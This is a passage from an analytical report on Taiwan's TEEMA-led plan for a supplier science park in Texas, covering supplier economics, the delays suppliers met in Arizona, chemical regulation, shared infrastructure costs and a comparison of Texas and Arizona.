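The second aim is for each park to have a single office that deals with the local government, so that each tenant wouldn't have to learn a new system of permits, inspections and taxes. But the office could only apply for approvals, and American cities, counties, states and federal agencies would still decide on them separately.

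Liu's third aim, facilities like those in Taiwan, is the least defined. He may have in mind something like TEEMA's planned park in Poland, which would have a production zone, a research and development centre, shared infrastructure and a centre for "smart city" services. Tenants would also get help running their local operations.

### How Taiwan's own science parks differ

Taiwan's government runs science parks that bring chipmakers, suppliers, universities and research institutes together. The first was in Hsinchu, and others followed in the centre and south of the island. TSMC has its headquarters and many of its production lines in these parks. The parks let companies train staff, solve production problems and respond to orders quickly, and Asia Business Daily credits them with fostering TSMC.

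Officials talked about exporting this system before TEEMA became the government's partner for the American parks. In November 2025 Wu Cheng-wen, who chairs the National Science and Technology Council, said he had discussed it at the APEC summit with American officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Wu argued that most customers for Taiwan's advanced chips are American, so working near them would cost less than keeping the whole industry in Taiwan's science parks.

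The Texas park would copy only part of Taiwan's system. In Taiwan, the state runs the parks and can coordinate them with its research, land and infrastructure policies. A TEEMA company in Texas would have none of those powers, and its investors would expect a profit. Hsinchu also grew up with chipmakers inside the park, whereas the Texas plan is for small suppliers whose main customers would be elsewhere. No university partner appears in the October announcement, although the trade agreement mentions training and joint research.

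Taiwan has little experience of parks built specifically for chip suppliers. Construction of its first one began on 12 June 2026, the same day as the signing ceremony for the loan guarantees. It is in Pingtung County, within the Southern Taiwan Science Park, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park* (2026). The state already runs the Science Park, whereas in Texas TEEMA would need a new organisation as well as a new site.

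### The Polish park as a test

TEEMA's park in Poland is the closest guide to what the association might do in Texas, because both parks have the same organiser and are meant for small Taiwanese firms. The Polish site is probably in Miękinia, near Wrocław. A report by 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, quotes a named official, TEEMA's deputy secretary-general, as saying that the association had chosen Miękinia, and the report's summary also gives that location. Elsewhere, the same report places the site in Kęty, a town in southern Poland more than 200 kilometres away.

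TEEMA's team visited Wrocław, Katowice and Łódź before it decided. It compared each area's existing industries, supply of skilled workers and infrastructure. The 150 hectares cover only the first phase. TEEMA wants to bring in companies that develop smart city technology as well as suppliers of AI servers and electric vehicles.

Poland has helped by putting roughly $100 million into infrastructure. Taiwan's economics ministry has promised to help TEEMA deal with Polish national and local authorities and to seek the lowest available tax rates for tenants. Taiwan's trade promotion body, TAITRA, is expanding its Warsaw office to guide investors through the whole process.

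The Taiwanese part of this arrangement resembles the help Kung has offered in Texas, but no equivalent of the Polish part has been confirmed there. If no American public body pays for roads and utilities, the developer will have to, and it will probably pass the cost on to tenants.

At $2 billion to $4 billion, the Texas park would cost 20 to 40 times what Poland has spent on infrastructure at Miękinia. The high cost of American land and construction is unlikely to explain such a gap. The ministry's range probably includes factory buildings, and perhaps the tenants' equipment, or else it is for a much larger site.

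Poland may also have a large customer for the tenants. In June 2026, Liu expected Foxconn to complete a contract by the end of the year for making electric vehicles in Poland, CNA reported. Suppliers could then choose the park there in order to sell to Foxconn. Texas already has large server plants that could buy from its park's tenants, though none has promised them orders.

TEEMA planned to start building at Miękinia by the end of 2026, but as of early December it was unclear whether work had begun. Starting on time would show that the association can choose a site and work with a foreign government, but not whether small suppliers will pay to move in, which matters more for the Texas park's finances.

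### Plans in other countries

TEEMA is also considering Mexico, India and the Philippines. It was still studying the Indian market in June 2026, and it held an investment forum on Mexico in July.

Liu said in July that the Philippines could become the fifth location, according to CNA's *劉揚偉：菲律賓納TEEMA科學園區規劃 因應主權AI在地化* (2026). He expected demand for computing power to keep growing over the next three to five years, and argued that countries that want AI data centres on their own soil will want the supply chain nearby. On this view, the parks are meant to meet demand in many countries, and the trade deal with Washington is only one reason to build them.

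A wider programme could help the Texas park if TEEMA learns from Poland how to recruit tenants and run a shared office. It could also make fundraising harder, because the same small suppliers would be choosing between several countries, and few could afford to build in more than one or two.

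## What do the small suppliers make, and why would they need a park?

The Texas park is meant for suppliers to chip factories and AI server plants. Some of their products are hard to ship, so their makers have a strong reason to build near American customers, while others are easy to export from Taiwan. The main difficulty for a small firm that needs to move is the cost of setting up alone. A park could spread part of that cost over many tenants.

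### What chip factories buy

Making a chip takes well over 1,000 steps, each with its own equipment and materials, according to *Testimony of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)* (Isaacs, 2026), from the US chip industry's trade body. A fab receives bulk chemicals such as acids and solvents by tanker and stores them in large tanks. It uses some specialty chemicals by the litre or millilitre, but these make up a large share of its chemical bill because they are hard to make to the required purity. Fabs can rarely swap one chemical for another because toolmakers design their machines around particular substances.

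Taiwanese firms supply both chemicals and gases for chipmaking. Chang Chun, a large chemicals group, makes hydrogen peroxide, and Sunlit makes hydrofluoric acid. Kuang Ming is the only supplier of sulphuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*. Taiwan Speciality Chemicals makes high-purity gases. When TSMC invited the company in 2020 to support the Arizona fab, the company planned warehouses in the US, the Taipei Times reported.

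TSMC has shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona, although bulk chemicals seem the best candidates for local production because they are heavy, often hazardous and in constant use. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained in January 2025 that chemical supplies cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, ThePrint reported. A new American acid plant therefore has to compete with imports on price, even though acid is expensive to move.

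Specialty chemicals are easier to ship, but a nearby factory can still help. Advanced packaging requires electroplating additives, and TSMC helped a Japanese company start making them in Taiwan instead of importing them. TSMC says the production cycle fell from 60 days to 20. The shorter distance may not explain the whole improvement, because TSMC also advised the supplier on equipment and quality control.

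Most parts for fabs can cross the Pacific too:

- Gudeng makes the pods that protect wafers as they move around a fab. It has a warehouse in Arizona and in March 2025 was considering its first American factory, the Taipei Times reported.
- Firms in central Taiwan make wafer-handling robots, fixtures and the chambers in which machines process wafers, according to TVBS News.
- Nichias and Gold Stone Development supply TSMC and plan to make plastic tubing that carries chemicals through a fab. Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC suppliers reportedly plan Taiwan plant for critical chipmaking tubing*, reports that dependence on imported tubing proved costly during the industry's last major supply crunch. The two companies are building their factory in Hsinchu, close to Taiwan's fabs.

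Repair and cleaning firms have the strongest reason to be close to the fabs. A stopped machine costs a fab money every minute, and poor transport in Hsinchu's early years forced support companies to be in the same place as the chipmakers, according to Fortune (2024).

Builders of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, also have to work on site, but they leave when the job is done. United Integrated Services (UIS), a Taiwanese builder, spent years in a "trailer city" of mobile offices beside TSMC's Phoenix site. A firm like this needs staff and storage nearby more than a permanent factory in a park.

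### What AI server plants buy

Wistron's Fort Worth factory makes the boards that carry Nvidia's processors, as Lee (2026), in *Wistron's Texas AI factory shows why US manufacturing still needs Taiwan*, describes. A plant of this kind buys bare circuit boards, connectors and many small electronic components. Foxconn's rack integration in Houston also requires metal frames, power supplies and cooling equipment. Size and weight are a rough guide to which of these parts a supplier would gain most from making nearby:

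| Part | Ease of shipping from Asia | What a nearby factory would add |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and circuit boards | Easy, because they are small and valuable for their weight | Quicker replacement of faulty batches |
| Power supplies | Fairly easy, but heavier | Smaller stocks and faster repairs |
| Liquid-cooling parts | Mixed: small plates ship easily, long pipes less so | Quick changes when parts do not fit or a joint leaks |
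| Chassis and racks | Poor, because much of the shipment is empty space | Lower freight costs and room for late design changes |

Import duties can change this ranking, since a tariff may make even a small connector worth producing in Texas.

Delta Electronics, the world's biggest maker of power supply systems, planned a 1.5-million-square-foot factory in Plano, near Dallas, according to *Tariff Threats Spur TSMC's Taiwan Peers to Seek US Expansion*, a March 2025 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. Delta, like King Slide, can set up in Texas without a park. A small maker of cooling parts may have the same customers but far less money to set up there on its own.

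### Why small firms find it harder to move alone

Many of the costs of opening a factory abroad do not shrink with firm size. A company with 50 employees needs lawyers, environmental permits and an accounting system, just as TSMC does, but has far less revenue to pay for them. Phoenix had never had a plant like TSMC's, so TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists who worked with local officials on some 18,000 rules. That is more than four times what Cica-Huntek, a Taiwanese maker of chemical delivery systems, paid for its entire American plant and office.

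Permits also cause delays. Sysgration, which makes components for vehicle electronics and energy management, found a suitable building in Plano but waited 12 months for approval of the sewage system. Its chairman told Bloomberg that the same step would have taken two months at most in Taiwan, China or South-East Asia. In Arizona, UIS expected an electrical inspection to take a day, but it took three months. Unlike a large company, a small one may run out of cash while paying rent and idle staff during such a delay.

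Chemical suppliers wait longest for their first sales. Testing and verifying chip-grade chemicals can take up to 12 months after a plant is built. The head of Chang Chun's Arizona business had been on site since 2021, and the plant was only entering trial production in late 2025. Loan guarantees can help a supplier borrow for such a project, but the supplier still has to pay interest before it has any income.

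A factory also needs enough orders to cover its running costs. Suppose a chemical plant breaks even at 60 percent of its capacity and the first fab nearby buys only 25 percent. The owner loses money until more customers arrive, and a two-year delay to the second fab could mean two more years of losses. TSMC postponed production at its second Arizona fab by two years, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2024).

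Finding other American customers may be difficult. The US chip industry spends about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and 95 percent of that goes to companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan, according to an October 2026 SIA report summarised in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). Suppliers from everywhere else, including Taiwan and South Korea, share the remaining 5 percent, about $1.35 billion. A Taiwanese firm that follows TSMC to the United States and then loses TSMC's orders would have to win business from established rivals.

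Still, TSS Holdings, an alliance of small Taiwanese suppliers, has sold Intel a system for carrying, cleaning and moving chip substrates (the bases on which finished chips sit), according to DIGITIMES's *How an alliance of Taiwanese chip suppliers cracked Intel's supply chain*.

### What happened to suppliers in Arizona

TSMC's Phoenix site is the best evidence of what happens when a large Taiwanese customer moves first. In April 2024 NIST, the agency that runs the federal chip subsidy programme, said that 14 of TSMC's direct suppliers planned to build or expand American plants. But Data Center Dynamics, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that at least five suppliers to TSMC and Intel had already delayed construction, including on several chemical projects.

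Their experiences since then have varied:

- Sunlit opened a $100 million hydrofluoric acid plant in Phoenix in October 2024, the Greater Phoenix Economic Council (2024) announced.
- Chang Chun postponed a $300 million factory by two years and began building a much smaller version in Casa Grande, a town south-east of Phoenix.
- LCY Chemical put its plant on hold. By late 2025 it said it was ready to start construction.
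- KPCT, a partnership involving the Kanto Group, planned to make 100,000 tonnes of sulphuric acid a year by 2025, according to Area Development's *KPCT Advanced Chemicals Plans Casa Grande, Arizona, Sulphuric Acid Plant* (2022). It postponed the project. A related company, KPPC, broke ground on a chemical plant in the same town in December 2025, as Construction Equipment Guide's *KPPC Advanced Chemicals Breaks Ground On Plant* (2026) reports. AZ Big Media gives late 2027 as the expected start of production.
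- Solvay, a European hydrogen peroxide maker, stopped work pending a review. It was worried about costs and the slow expansion of TSMC and Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and TSMC face chip fab construction delays and supplier woes*. It is unclear whether the project has resumed.
- Topco Scientific, a materials distributor, paused a planned logistics centre but now provides local services for other suppliers.
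- Cica-Huntek opened its Phoenix plant in July 2026. It had paid about $8 million for a building of 25,880 square feet, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Cica-Huntek Chemical Technology Celebrates Opening Of New Facility In Phoenix* (2026).

Reports differ on whether Chang Chun has finished qualifying. iClarified's *Apple's U.S. Chip Supply Chain Gets Major Boost* (2025) says that Chang Chun and Sunlit had both passed TSMC's quality tests by November 2025, and that Intel and Samsung were interested in buying from them. Nikkei Asia, a stronger source, reported that Chang Chun had yet to complete final qualification.

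Most of these companies slowed down or built less, and several returned once demand looked more secure. TSMC had planned a single $12 billion fab when UIS committed to Arizona in 2021, but by 2025 it had plans for at least eight facilities. Stacy Yang, a director at Topco, said suppliers had doubted for a time whether their American investments would pay off, but new commitments had restored their confidence. Profits fell sharply at UIS and Marketech, another Taiwanese builder, before each company's market value rose more than 60 percent during 2025.

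This suggests that firm orders would draw suppliers to the Texas park more reliably than an offer of land. Five of the companies that delayed or cut back their projects had already bought land in Casa Grande.

#### How much more it costs

Three executives told Nikkei Asia in early 2024 that a plant in Arizona cost four or five times as much to build as one in Asia. The ratio may have been unusually high because TSMC, Intel and their suppliers were competing for the same construction workers at the time, and it may not apply to Texas. Wei's comparison of chemical prices, made a year later, also gave a factor of five.

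Wei said the Arizona fab also took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*.

Costs remain high after a factory opens. Huang (2026) reports in *TSS Holdings warns long-term US operating costs are the main barrier* that TSS and its 18 member firms said in June 2026 that heavy long-term costs were the main problem for small suppliers building in the United States. Automation can reduce the wage bill. Sysgration spent $30 million, which a small supplier may not have, on four production lines in Plano. Each line needs four workers instead of 20 or 30, but the company's costs were still about twice what they would have been in Mexico.

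#### Rules on chemicals

After visiting TSMC's Arizona site in May 2026, Yeh Chun-hsien of the National Development Council said that regulations would have to change before the chemical and equipment suppliers TSMC wants could follow it there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The report does not specify which regulations.

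The Toxic Substances Control Act is one likely obstacle. A company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a chemical that is new to the American market. The agency has 90 days to review a notice but often takes longer. Its backlog was 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to the *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The American Chemistry Council, an industry body that wants faster decisions, counted 446 new chemicals under review in early 2026, including 307 that had been there for a year or more.

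The law probably matters less for common acids, which have been on the American market for decades. Their makers still need permits for air emissions, wastewater and storage. It matters more for new specialty chemicals. If TSMC already imports a substance, the EPA has normally approved it already, but some approvals cover only one company or only imports, so a supplier that moved production to Texas might need a new one.

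In September 2025 the EPA began to prioritise reviews of new chemicals for data centre projects and related equipment, the agency announced in a 2025 news release. Five months later, few manufacturers had applied and the EPA had accepted only one chemical, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026).

### What tenants could share

A park can save its tenants the most money on equipment that is expensive to build and that one small firm would not fully use, such as a wastewater treatment plant. Chemical makers, circuit board factories and metal finishers all must clean their wastewater before it enters a public sewer.

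Suppose, hypothetically, that a park's shared treatment plant costs $60 million and a small plant for a single factory costs $8 million. If 30 tenants split the cost of the shared plant equally, each pays $2 million instead of $8 million, and together they save $180 million.

The saving depends on how many tenants come:

| Tenants sharing the $60 million plant | Cost to each | Compared with an $8 million plant of its own |
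|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2 million | Saves $6 million |
| 15 | $4 million | Saves $4 million |
| 8 | $7.5 million | Saves $0.5 million |
| 5 | $12 million | Costs $4 million more |

With fewer than eight tenants, each would do better to build its own. The developer could protect the first tenants by charging each tenant a fixed $2 million, but with only five it would collect $10 million and have to cover the other $50 million itself.

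Suppliers have a reason to wait, because the park becomes cheaper for each firm after others have signed up. The developer could reduce the risk by building the treatment plant in stages or by asking for binding commitments before construction starts. But smaller stages would cost more per tenant, and small suppliers may be unwilling to commit before they have orders.

Waste containing hydrofluoric acid needs different treatment from waste containing copper, so 30 factories might need several treatment systems. A firm that only assembles connectors would have little reason to pay for any of them.

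Shared infrastructure could also save time. If the developer obtained sewage approval before the first tenant arrived, a firm like Sysgration might avoid most of its 12-month wait, though it would still need permits for its own processes.

#### Sharing without a park

Taiwanese suppliers already share some costs in the United States without a common site. In Arizona, Sunlit stores materials for Kuang Ming, which has no plant there. Topco offers local services to chemical, materials and equipment makers that cannot afford a full American operation.

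TSS is the most developed of these arrangements. Gudeng and its partners formed it in 2023 with eight companies, and about ten more joined a second group in 2025. Members share distribution, customer service and access to expensive testing facilities. For the system that Intel adopted, Gudeng supplied the carriers, Asia Neo Tech the cleaning and drying equipment, and Symtek the automated transport. DIGITIMES reports that the alliance is preparing a third group.

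A park would have to offer something these arrangements cannot, such as shared pipes, treatment plants and roads. It could also offer a laboratory where suppliers test products with a major customer. TSMC plans a laboratory of this kind, with small cleanrooms, at an industrial park in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and expects it to make validating materials and equipment 25 to 50 percent more efficient, according to the Taipei Times. TSMC has announced nothing similar for Texas.

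The firms that would gain most from a shared wastewater treatment plant are mainly chemical makers, but the park would be closer to the server assemblers than to TSMC's fabs. If it fills with makers of chassis, connectors and power supplies, they would need warehouses and help with permits more than a large treatment plant, and they would save less by sharing facilities than chemical makers would.

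## Why does the plan start in Texas?

TSMC's advanced American fabs are all in Arizona, yet Taiwan wants to build its first American supplier park in Texas. The most likely reason is that Taiwanese companies assemble AI servers in Texas and need many parts for them. TSMC may also build a fab in the state, but it would not start production until 2031.

In July 2026, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, added $100 billion to the company's planned investment in Arizona for chipmaking and advanced packaging, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). On 4 December, Wei broke ground on the fifth phase of the Phoenix site and announced a further $100 billion for the United States. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) puts the potential total at $365 billion, although TSMC's latest formal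 statements still give $265 billion. It is unclear how much of the new money, if any, would go to Texas.

### The server plants

In June 2026, Kung said TEEMA's overseas parks should prioritize the local market and links with local industry, CNA reported. Texas fits those priorities for server parts because several possible customers are already there or coming.

| Company | Place | Reported investment | Product | Stage |
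|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Houston | No separate figure | AI server racks and clusters | Six plants |
| Wistron | Fort Worth | $761 million for two plants | Boards with Nvidia processors | First plant opened in July 2026 |
| Lite-On | McKinney, north of Dallas | Nearly $919 million | Power equipment for AI data centres | Announced in July 2026 |
| Delta Electronics | Plano, north of Dallas | No figure | Power supplies | Planned in March 2025 |
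| Inventec | Texas, town not named | NT$2.6 billion (about $85 million) | Servers | Planned in 2025 |

The Wistron figure comes from a promotional release by Jetton Solutions, a consultancy that helps Taiwanese firms invest in the United States. In 2025 Taiwan News put Wistron's Texas investment at NT$14 billion, or about $460 million, so the company may have enlarged its plans. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan saved U.S. chip industry* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the plant's opening in July and signed the first GB300 made there.

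Lite-On's factory would employ more than 600 people, according to *Governor Abbott announces massive AI tech investment in North Texas* (Rowe, 2026). Lite-On and Delta could buy metal cases, connectors and circuit boards from the park's tenants. But a small firm that makes complete power supplies would face two much larger Taiwanese rivals already in the state.

The $2.9 billion that Wang counted in Texas is nearly half of the about $6 billion that the same eight manufacturers have committed to factory sites across the United States. Their server plants make Texas a strong choice for the first park, but their investment elsewhere gives the government a reason to consider other states later.

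Investments in server assembly strengthened an existing preference for Texas. J.W. Kuo, then the economics minister, had named the state as a possible location in May 2024, almost a year before Nvidia announced that it would build AI supercomputers there.

TEEMA's membership probably strengthened the case for Texas too. The association represents electronics manufacturers, whereas a chip industry association might have started in Phoenix. TEEMA's chairman also runs the company with six plants in Houston.

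### Chipmakers already in the state

Texas has had a chip industry for decades and has long exported more chips than any other state, according to *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing thanks to public grants* (Cobler, 2026). A supplier in the park could therefore look for customers other than TSMC.

Samsung has made chips in Austin for about 30 years and has a newer site in Taylor, north-east of the city. Texas Instruments plans to spend more than $60 billion on American chip production, including up to $40 billion on four fabs in north Texas. It mostly makes analogue and control chips for cars, factories and household electronics. These chips need less advanced processes than TSMC's AI processors, so a chemical maker might find the purity requirements easier to meet but would probably earn less per litre.

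In May 2025 GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of silicon wafers, opened a $3.5 billion plant in Sherman, about 100 kilometres north of Dallas. At the opening it announced another $4 billion for its American operations, which include the 142-acre Sherman campus and a factory in Missouri. Manufacturing Dive reports that the company received $406 million in federal chip subsidies and planned to employ up to 650 people in Sherman by the end of 2028.

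A supplier in Texas can also serve Arizona. GlobalWafers' plant is to supply TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, more than 1,500 kilometres away. Wafers are thin, light and expensive, so freight adds little to their price, and power costs can matter more than distance from the customer. The company's chair, Hsu Hsiu-lan, has cited cheap and plentiful electricity as a major advantage of Texas.

The largest new project is Terafab, a chip complex that SpaceX plans to build with Tesla in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. The first phase would cost $16.8 billion and create about 3,000 jobs. SpaceX wants more than 100 million square feet under one roof, which would make it the largest structure in the world, according to *SpaceX to Build $16.8B, 100 MSF Semiconductor Manufacturing Plant in Grimes County* (Williams, 2026). SpaceX has not published a construction timetable. Intel joined the project in April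 2026, but SpaceX and Tesla still have to negotiate specific spending commitments. A small supplier could not yet safely build a factory that depends on orders from Terafab.

### Would TSMC build in Texas?

On TSMC's earnings call of 15 October 2026, Wei said the company was considering Texas among other places outside Arizona. "We send the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation," he said (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). He said large American customers wanted more production in the United States.

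Reports have since linked TSMC to several places in the state:

| Place | Reported project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas area | Six advanced fabs | Unconfirmed reports in September 2026 |
| Grimes County | Production at Terafab | Wei and Elon Musk have both confirmed talks |
| Sherman | Two fabs for $45 billion | State documents that do not name the manufacturer, and press reports of talks with TSMC |
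| Brazos County | A $22.6 billion project | A filing by TSMC |

When the Dallas report appeared, Wu Cheng-wen of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council said that Texas might be an option because it had a chip industry, but that TSMC's board would have to decide (SETN, *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變*, 2026). At the time, *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) put the cost of each fab at $20 billion or more, so six would cost at least $120 billion.

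One obstacle in the Terafab talks is who would run the fabs. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and operate the complex, and that TSMC might sublease part of it. On 15 October, Wei said that any fab TSMC used there "has to be run by TSMC". A sublease in which TSMC ran its own section might satisfy both men, but neither has announced an agreement.

In early November, attention moved to Sherman. 이 (2026), in *TSMC, 美텍사스 투자…삼성 안방서 격돌*, cited the Dallas Business Journal in reporting that negotiations over a site there were in their final stages. The state documents reported by Wang (2026) in *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* give an average cost of $22.5 billion per fab. That is almost exactly the cost of the Brazos project, which makes TSMC a plausible candidate for the unnamed manufacturer, but the match is weak evidence because other advanced fabs cost about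 as much.

The Brazos filing is the best evidence because it names TSMC. The project would start making 2-nanometre or better chips in 2031, according to Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026). About $14 billion would go on tools and equipment, mostly in 2030. The site would make its own masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits on wafers. KXXV's *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* (2026) reports that the project could bring thousands of jobs.

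TSMC is seeking local tax breaks for the project. Companies usually apply for tax breaks before they choose a site, because the breaks are meant to influence that choice. They may also apply in more than one place. The filing shows that TSMC is seriously considering Brazos County, but it could still choose Sherman, both or neither.

On 28 November, *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) described Arizona as "on the back burner" for further expansion. That description looks too strong given the groundbreaking in Phoenix six days later. TSMC appears to be considering Texas as a second location while it continues to build in Arizona.

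If the park opened in 2028, a maker of server parts could sell to Foxconn or Wistron immediately. A chemical supplier that came to serve TSMC would wait about three years for the Brazos fab to start production, although it could use some of that time to get its products approved. Firms that install equipment and pipes would have work earlier, in 2030.

### Texas and Arizona compared

Neither the ministry nor TEEMA has published a comparison of the two states. The approximate figures below show some of the main measurable differences for a supplier.

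| | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Road distance to TSMC's Phoenix fabs | 1,700 km from Dallas, 1,900 km from Houston | Within about 100 km for many suppliers |
| Main state tax on companies | 0.75 percent of "margin" | 4.9 percent of profit |
| State tax on wages | None | 2.5 percent |
| Industrial electricity in 2024 | 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Rainfall in a typical year | 1,250 mm in Houston | Under 200 mm in Phoenix |
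| Labour force | More than 15 million | Under 4 million |
| Land in private hands | 95 percent | Less than 20 percent |

Texas has no ordinary corporate income tax. It charges a franchise tax on a company's margin, which for a manufacturer is usually its revenue minus the cost of the goods it sells. Suppose a supplier earns $20 million in revenue, all from customers in its own state, spends $14 million producing the goods it sells, and has a profit of $1 million after its other expenses. It would owe $45,000 in Texas (0.75 percent of its $6 million margin) and $49,000 in Arizona (4.9 percent of its $1 million profit).

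The difference is small, and it reverses if the supplier makes no profit, because Texas would still charge $45,000 while Arizona would charge no corporate income tax. New factories often lose money at first, so Texas's lack of a corporate income tax is worth less to a small newcomer than it may seem.

Property tax is likely to cost a company more than the franchise tax. Texas school districts, cities and counties rely heavily on it, and they tax machinery and inventory as well as land and buildings. At an assumed rate of 2 percent, the tax on a factory and equipment worth $10 million would be $200,000 a year, more than four times the franchise tax in the example. This is why companies in Texas ask for relief from local taxes in particular.

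At 2024 prices, a supplier that used 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year would pay about $600,000 for it in Texas and $800,000 in Arizona. The saving matters to a maker of wafers or industrial gases, but much less to a firm that assembles connectors.

Power is cheap in Texas, but the state's main grid has few connections to neighbouring grids, so it cannot import much electricity in an emergency. During a winter storm in February 2021, the grid operator ordered widespread blackouts, and Samsung's Austin fab needed more than a month to recover. A park could install backup generation, but its tenants would eventually pay for it.

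Arizona is a desert state that depends partly on the overused Colorado River for water. When Yeh Chun-hsien of the National Development Council visited TSMC's Phoenix site in May 2026, Focus Taiwan named water and labour as the project's challenges. Much of west Texas is also dry, but Houston gets at least six times as much rain as Phoenix, which helps firms that wash or plate metal. Houston also has floods and hurricanes, so a developer there would have to spend more on drainage and storm protection.

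Texas has about four times as many workers as Arizona, but Kuo said in 2024 that it was short of talent. A large workforce may still not include enough technicians with chip or server experience, particularly if Terafab, Lite-On and GlobalWafers are all recruiting. High American wages are a problem in both states. Taiwan News reported in 2025 that Foxconn was considering humanoid robots for a Texas factory that makes Nvidia servers.

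A developer in Texas can usually buy land by negotiating directly with a private owner. Around Phoenix, much of the undeveloped land belongs to the state, which sells it at auction. TSMC bought its Phoenix site that way. Land prices can't be usefully compared until TEEMA names a town, because prices near Houston differ greatly from those in a rural county.

Taiwanese officials have stressed that Texas can balance supply chains based in Mexico, where several Taiwanese server makers have plants. Texas's advantage depends on which plants a supplier wants to reach. Phoenix is closer than Houston or Dallas to Ciudad Juárez, a centre of server assembly across the border from El Paso. But Texas is much closer to Monterrey, another manufacturing centre, and has the busiest freight crossing on the border, at Laredo.

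### What Texas offers, and to whom

Texas has courted Taiwan for a long time. The two have had a sister-state relationship since 1988, the state legislature has a group of members friendly to Taiwan, and Governor Greg Abbott set up a Texas office in Taipei in 2024.

The state legislature has also put more than $1.5 billion into incentives for the chip industry since 2023, Cobler reports. The three main programmes are the Texas Enterprise Fund, which pays grants for jobs; the Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund, which supports chip projects; and the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI) programme, which reduces part of the school property tax on large new factories for ten years.

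Small suppliers would find it hard to use these incentives. The Enterprise Fund gave SpaceX $30 million for Terafab, or $10,000 for each expected job. At that rate, a supplier with 50 workers would get $500,000, if it qualified. To qualify for JETI in a county with at least 750,000 people, such as those containing Houston and Dallas, a company must invest at least $200 million and create 75 jobs, which few of the park's tenants would do.

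The JETI requirements are much lower in small counties. In counties with fewer than 100,000 people, a $20 million investment and ten jobs can be enough. Grimes County, where Terafab is planned, is one of these. The choice of county could therefore decide whether tenants qualify for the tax reduction on their own. It is unclear whether a park could apply on behalf of many small factories at once.

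Taiwan's economics ministry opened an office in Dallas in 2025 to help companies expand, its third such base abroad after Prague and Fukuoka, according to Taiwan News. The opening coincided with a trade fair in the city that attracted about 150 Taiwanese firms. Taiwan News also reported that Taiwanese companies had been the largest source of foreign direct investment in Texas over the previous 18 months.

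The three offices are in the countries that the ministry chose for overseas parks in July 2024: the Czech Republic, Japan and the United States. This suggests that the ministry already saw Texas as its main American base in 2025, before TSMC showed any public interest in the state. But an office does not guarantee a park, since TEEMA chose Poland for its first site even though the ministry had no such office there.

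### Which suppliers would do better in Arizona?

Texas suits firms that make bulky server parts, such as chassis, racks and long cooling pipes. It also suits makers of cables and circuit boards that have to respond quickly when an assembler changes a design. Makers of light, expensive products can choose either state based on electricity, tax and labour.

Firms that clean or repair parts for TSMC would be better placed near Phoenix. Suppose a fab sends out ten sets of parts for cleaning every day and each set spends two days at the cleaning plant. If the plant is nearby, about 20 sets are away from the fab at any time. A truck with one driver needs about two days to travel between Phoenix and Houston, so a plant in Houston would keep each set away for six days, and about 60 sets would be away at any time. If each set costs $20,000, the fab would need another $800,000 of spare parts, not counting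 freight costs.

Arizona also suits suppliers of bulk chemicals and gases, which are hard to ship, and suppliers of advanced packaging materials while TSMC expands that work in Phoenix. Arizona has had problems too, including delays to chemical plants in Casa Grande, but moving to Texas would not bring those suppliers closer to TSMC's orders before 2031.

Chemical makers could still choose Texas if they had contracts with Samsung or Texas Instruments. The state's large petrochemical industry, much of it around Houston, might also provide raw materials and workers who know how to handle hazardous substances.

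### Where in Texas?

The server plants form two groups. Foxconn is in Houston, while Wistron, Delta and Lite-On have chosen the Dallas–Fort Worth area, nearly 400 kilometres to the north. A chassis maker next to Foxconn would be about four hours by truck from Wistron. The park cannot be close to both areas, so its location will favour some customers over others.

Houston is still the only Texas location that Taiwanese officials are known to have assessed for the park. The council assessed it in its May 2026 review. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung's visit in November is consistent with choosing Houston, but he did not announce a site. The ministry has not confirmed the report that the organisers have secured land.

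Brazos County would be a compromise, since it is about 150 kilometres from Houston and next to Grimes County. A park there would be within reach of Foxconn and close to both Terafab and the possible TSMC fab. A park in Sherman would be nearer to Wistron, GlobalWafers and Texas Instruments. No report links the park to either place, and news about a TSMC site in Texas is not evidence of where TEEMA will build.

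Some of the coverage also has a common origin. In July, *Texas emerges as frontrunner for Taiwan firms* (Tu, 2026) presented the state as the leading candidate for a Taiwanese science park. The article appeared four days after the Jetton Solutions release, and its opening closely follows the release's argument that companies no longer ask whether to invest in America, only in which state. The founder of Jetton, a consultancy, helped set up the Texas office in Taipei and works with Taiwanese companies considering American investments. Kung's October statement is much better evidence that Texas comes first, but it did not name a town.

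## What could delay the park or keep suppliers away?

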